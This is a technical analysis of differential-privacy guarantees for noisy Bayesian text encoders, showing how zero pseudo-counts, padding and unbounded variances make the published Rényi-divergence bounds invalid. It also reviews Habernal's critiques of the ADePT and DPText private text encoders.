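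The Rényi divergence of order 2.1 between two Gaussians can be infinite. It is finite only if the first variance is less than 1.91 times the second, whereas the limit at order 1.1 is 11 times. The clipping rule for standard deviations is designed for the limit at order 1.1 and allows variance ratios well above 1.91.

Some of the published values fit neither reading. The part of ε above the floor is c(λ)/λ, an exponential average of divergences, so it can't exceed the largest of them. On STS-B, the fixed-noise encoder has a Bayesian ε of 20.35, which is 9.9 above the floor. Its maximum divergence is 1.74 at order 1.1, which corresponds to 3.32 at order 2.1. The accountant's allowance for unseen data could add to ε, but it would have to supply most of that 9.9.

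The speech experiment has the opposite problem. The clipped model's Bayesian ε of 9.90 is below the floor, so no divergence can produce it at the stated δ with a multiplier of 1.1. An ε of 9.90 would require a multiplier of at least 1.16 or a larger δ.

Even a correct value of 10.47 would be a weak guarantee, since an ε of 10 already allows near-certainty under pure DP.

### Whether the divergence is finite

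A finite published maximum is meaningful only if the true divergence is finite for every pair. At order 1.1, this requires every ratio of variances and of pseudo-counts to be below 11. If even one of tens of thousands of coordinates violates this condition, the total divergence is infinite.

The reversed Gaussian term in the printed formula matters little here, because the maximum over all pairs is still infinite if any pair's term is infinite. The reversal can change NVDP's maximum, but the true value is at most twice the printed one, because no pair's weight term or Gaussian term can exceed the printed maximum. Doubling D raises the accuracy caps on SST-2 and QNLI only to 72% and 53%, far below the reported accuracies.

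Pseudo-counts are a more serious problem. El Zein and Henderson note that their layer can drop a token by setting its pseudo-count to zero, and that the training penalty encourages some pseudo-counts to reach zero. A token with a pseudo-count of zero always has a weight of zero. If the token in the same position of another text has a positive pseudo-count, its weight is always positive, so anyone who sees a single code can tell the two texts apart with certainty. The divergence is therefore infinite at every order.

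The clipped model doesn't rule this out, because its listed minimum pseudo-count is 0. To keep every ratio below 11, the minimum would have to exceed 1/11 (about 0.091) if the maximum is 1, or about 0.045 if the maximum is 0.5.

Software can easily miss such a failure. Suppose each text has one token and the prior has a pseudo-count of 1. The token's pseudo-count is 0.05 for x and 1 for x', a ratio of 20, so the divergence from x to x' is infinite. The closed formula contains the gamma function of −0.045. Common log-gamma routines accept a negative argument and return the logarithm of the gamma function's absolute value, so the formula gives −1.9. A program that adds this number to the Gaussian terms lowers a total that should be infinite. Programmers can check the formula against an independent source, *Rényi Divergence Measures for Commonly Used Univariate Continuous Distributions* by Gil,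 Alajaji and Linder, which also lists closed forms for Gaussian and Dirichlet distributions. They still have to check the conditions under which the formula holds.

Texts of different lengths cause the same problem, because padding tokens have a pseudo-count of 0. If one review has five tokens and another six, the sixth weight is always zero for the first and always positive for the second. Test sets contain texts of many lengths, so the maximum over all pairs should be infinite. The published maxima are finite, so the calculation must have handled padding differently from this description. Replacing 0 with 0.001 wouldn't fix this, because the divergence from the shorter text to the longer one would still be infinite unless the longer text's token had a pseudo-count below 0.011.

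The clipped model also has no enforced upper limit on its variances, only the argument that training keeps every standard deviation at or below the prior's. Training may tend to do this, but it doesn't limit what the network can output for a new text. The task loss doesn't always favour less noise, because an encoder can signal a class through the width of its noise, and training for accuracy could then widen the noise for one class. If a coordinate's standard deviation is at the minimum for one text and 1% above the prior's for another, the ratio of variances is 11.2 and the divergence is infinite. The divergence is infinite even at exactly the prior's value, which is the value that padding tokens have.

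### Test pairs and unseen texts

A maximum over test pairs covers only those pairs, but local DP has to cover every text a user might encode, including texts unlike any in the test set.

Some new texts will form pairs whose divergence exceeds the published maximum, even when they come from the same source as the test texts. If n test texts and one new text are all drawn at random from the same population, each is equally likely to be in the pair with the largest divergence. That pair contains two of the n + 1 texts, so the new text is in it with probability 2/(n + 1), if there are no ties. With 2,000 test texts, this is about one in 1,000, so among a million users with one text each, roughly 1,000 would have a text that exceeds the published maximum when paired with some test text. The calculation does not limit how large the excess might be.

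A bound for unseen texts has to come from limits that the encoder enforces on every input. On MRPC, the clipped BERT-Base model limits each token's mean vector to length 2, so two mean vectors can be up to 4 apart. Even if every standard deviation equals the prior's value of 1, the equal-noise formula allows a divergence of 1.1 · 4²/2 = 8.8 per token at order 1.1. For a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 880, while the reported maximum is 0.013. Actual texts may stay far below 880, but the clipping does not guarantee a lower value.

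### Earlier private text encoders whose proofs failed

Published privacy claims for text encoders have been wrong before. In *When differential privacy meets NLP*, Habernal (2021) examined ADePT, a system by Krishna and colleagues. ADePT encodes a sentence as a vector r, shortens r to Euclidean length C if it is longer, adds noise to every coordinate and decodes the result into a new sentence. Krishna and colleagues claimed that ADePT satisfies pure ε-DP for any two sentences.

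ADePT adds Laplace noise, so its privacy loss depends on the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates. Krishna and colleagues instead scaled the noise to the largest Euclidean distance between two clipped vectors, which is 2C. Habernal used a two-dimensional example to disprove their claim that the privacy loss is at most ε. The vectors (⅔C, ⅔C) and (−⅔C, −⅔C) are short enough to escape clipping, but their absolute differences add up to 8C/3, so the privacy loss can reach 4ε/3.

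The error grows with the dimension n, because the correct value is 2C√n. Krishna and colleagues didn't state their n, but for typical sizes of 32 to 1,024, the value they used was too small by a factor of about 6 to 32. A stated ε of 1 would then be between about 6 and 32.

Habernal also simulated 10,000 encoder outputs to see how many pairs were further apart than ADePT's proof allowed. When the coordinates were spread evenly between −C and C, almost every pair exceeded the allowed distance with as few as 32 dimensions. Clipping the sum of the coordinates' absolute values or adding √n times as much noise would repair the proof, but Habernal expected either change to make the rewritten text less useful.

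In the second case, the noise was sampled incorrectly. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (Habernal, 2022) studies DPText, a method by Beigi and colleagues that also adds Laplace noise to a text's vector and learns ε during training. Habernal investigated because DPText's accuracy looked "too good to be true" for such small values of ε.

To train through a random step, DPText draws a uniform random number v and transforms it into noise with the formula

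−b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|),

where b sets the scale. The formula produces Laplace noise if v lies between −½ and ½. DPText drew v between 0 and 1. For v below ½, the result is always positive, and for v above ½, the logarithm has a negative argument and is undefined. However the software treats the undefined values, the noise is never negative.

Suppose one person's value is 0 and another's is 1. An output of 0.1 can come from the first but never from the second, so the privacy loss is infinite. The Laplace mechanism is private, and DPText's proof correctly relied on it, but the sampler implemented a different mechanism.

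Habernal proposed a test that can catch both kinds of error. The mechanism receives a vector of n zeros or n ones, and an attacker guesses the input by rounding each noisy coordinate to 0 or 1 and taking a majority vote. The attacker's success rate over 10 million runs on each input gives an estimate of the privacy loss. The correct Laplace mechanism stayed within its stated ε at every dimension from 1 to 128. ADePT's measured loss grew rapidly with the dimension, and DPText's was infinite at every dimension.

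Like the accuracy cap, this test can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, because a better attack might succeed where this one fails. The accuracy cap needs no access to the encoder, since the published task classifier serves as the attacker. But the cap detects only leakage that helps with the task, so an encoder could pass it and still reveal the author's name in every code.

### What a valid worst-case bound requires

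For a Gaussian encoder with random token weights, a worst-case Rényi bound has to meet these conditions:

- The recipient learns about the text only through the code. Attention queries, padding masks and any noise parameters sent with the code count as part of it.
- Every text has the same padded length, with padding that the encoder treats like any other token. Otherwise the guarantee covers only texts of equal length and doesn't hide the length.
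- The encoder enforces limits on the means, variances and pseudo-counts for every input, as the last step before sampling. The ratio of the largest to the smallest allowed variance, and likewise for pseudo-counts, stays strictly below α/(α − 1) at the chosen order.
- The bound follows from these limits, in both directions, as a sum over all tokens and coordinates.
- The software draws its noise from the distribution in the proof and does so whenever it releases a code.
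- The conversion to ε uses a multiplier equal to the order minus one, and the analyst compares several orders.

A simpler design can meet all of them. The encoder pads every text to the same number of tokens, joins the mean vectors into one long vector and shortens it to length C if necessary. It then adds Gaussian noise with the same σ to every coordinate and uses no random weights. Any two vectors are at most 2C apart, so

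D_α ≤ 2αC²/σ²

for every pair of texts and at every order.

With σ = 2C, the exact ε is at most 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but no classifier can exceed 69% accuracy on a balanced two-class task. The 91.7% accuracy reported for SST-2 would be possible only if σ were reduced to about 0.72C, which raises the guaranteed ε to about 15.
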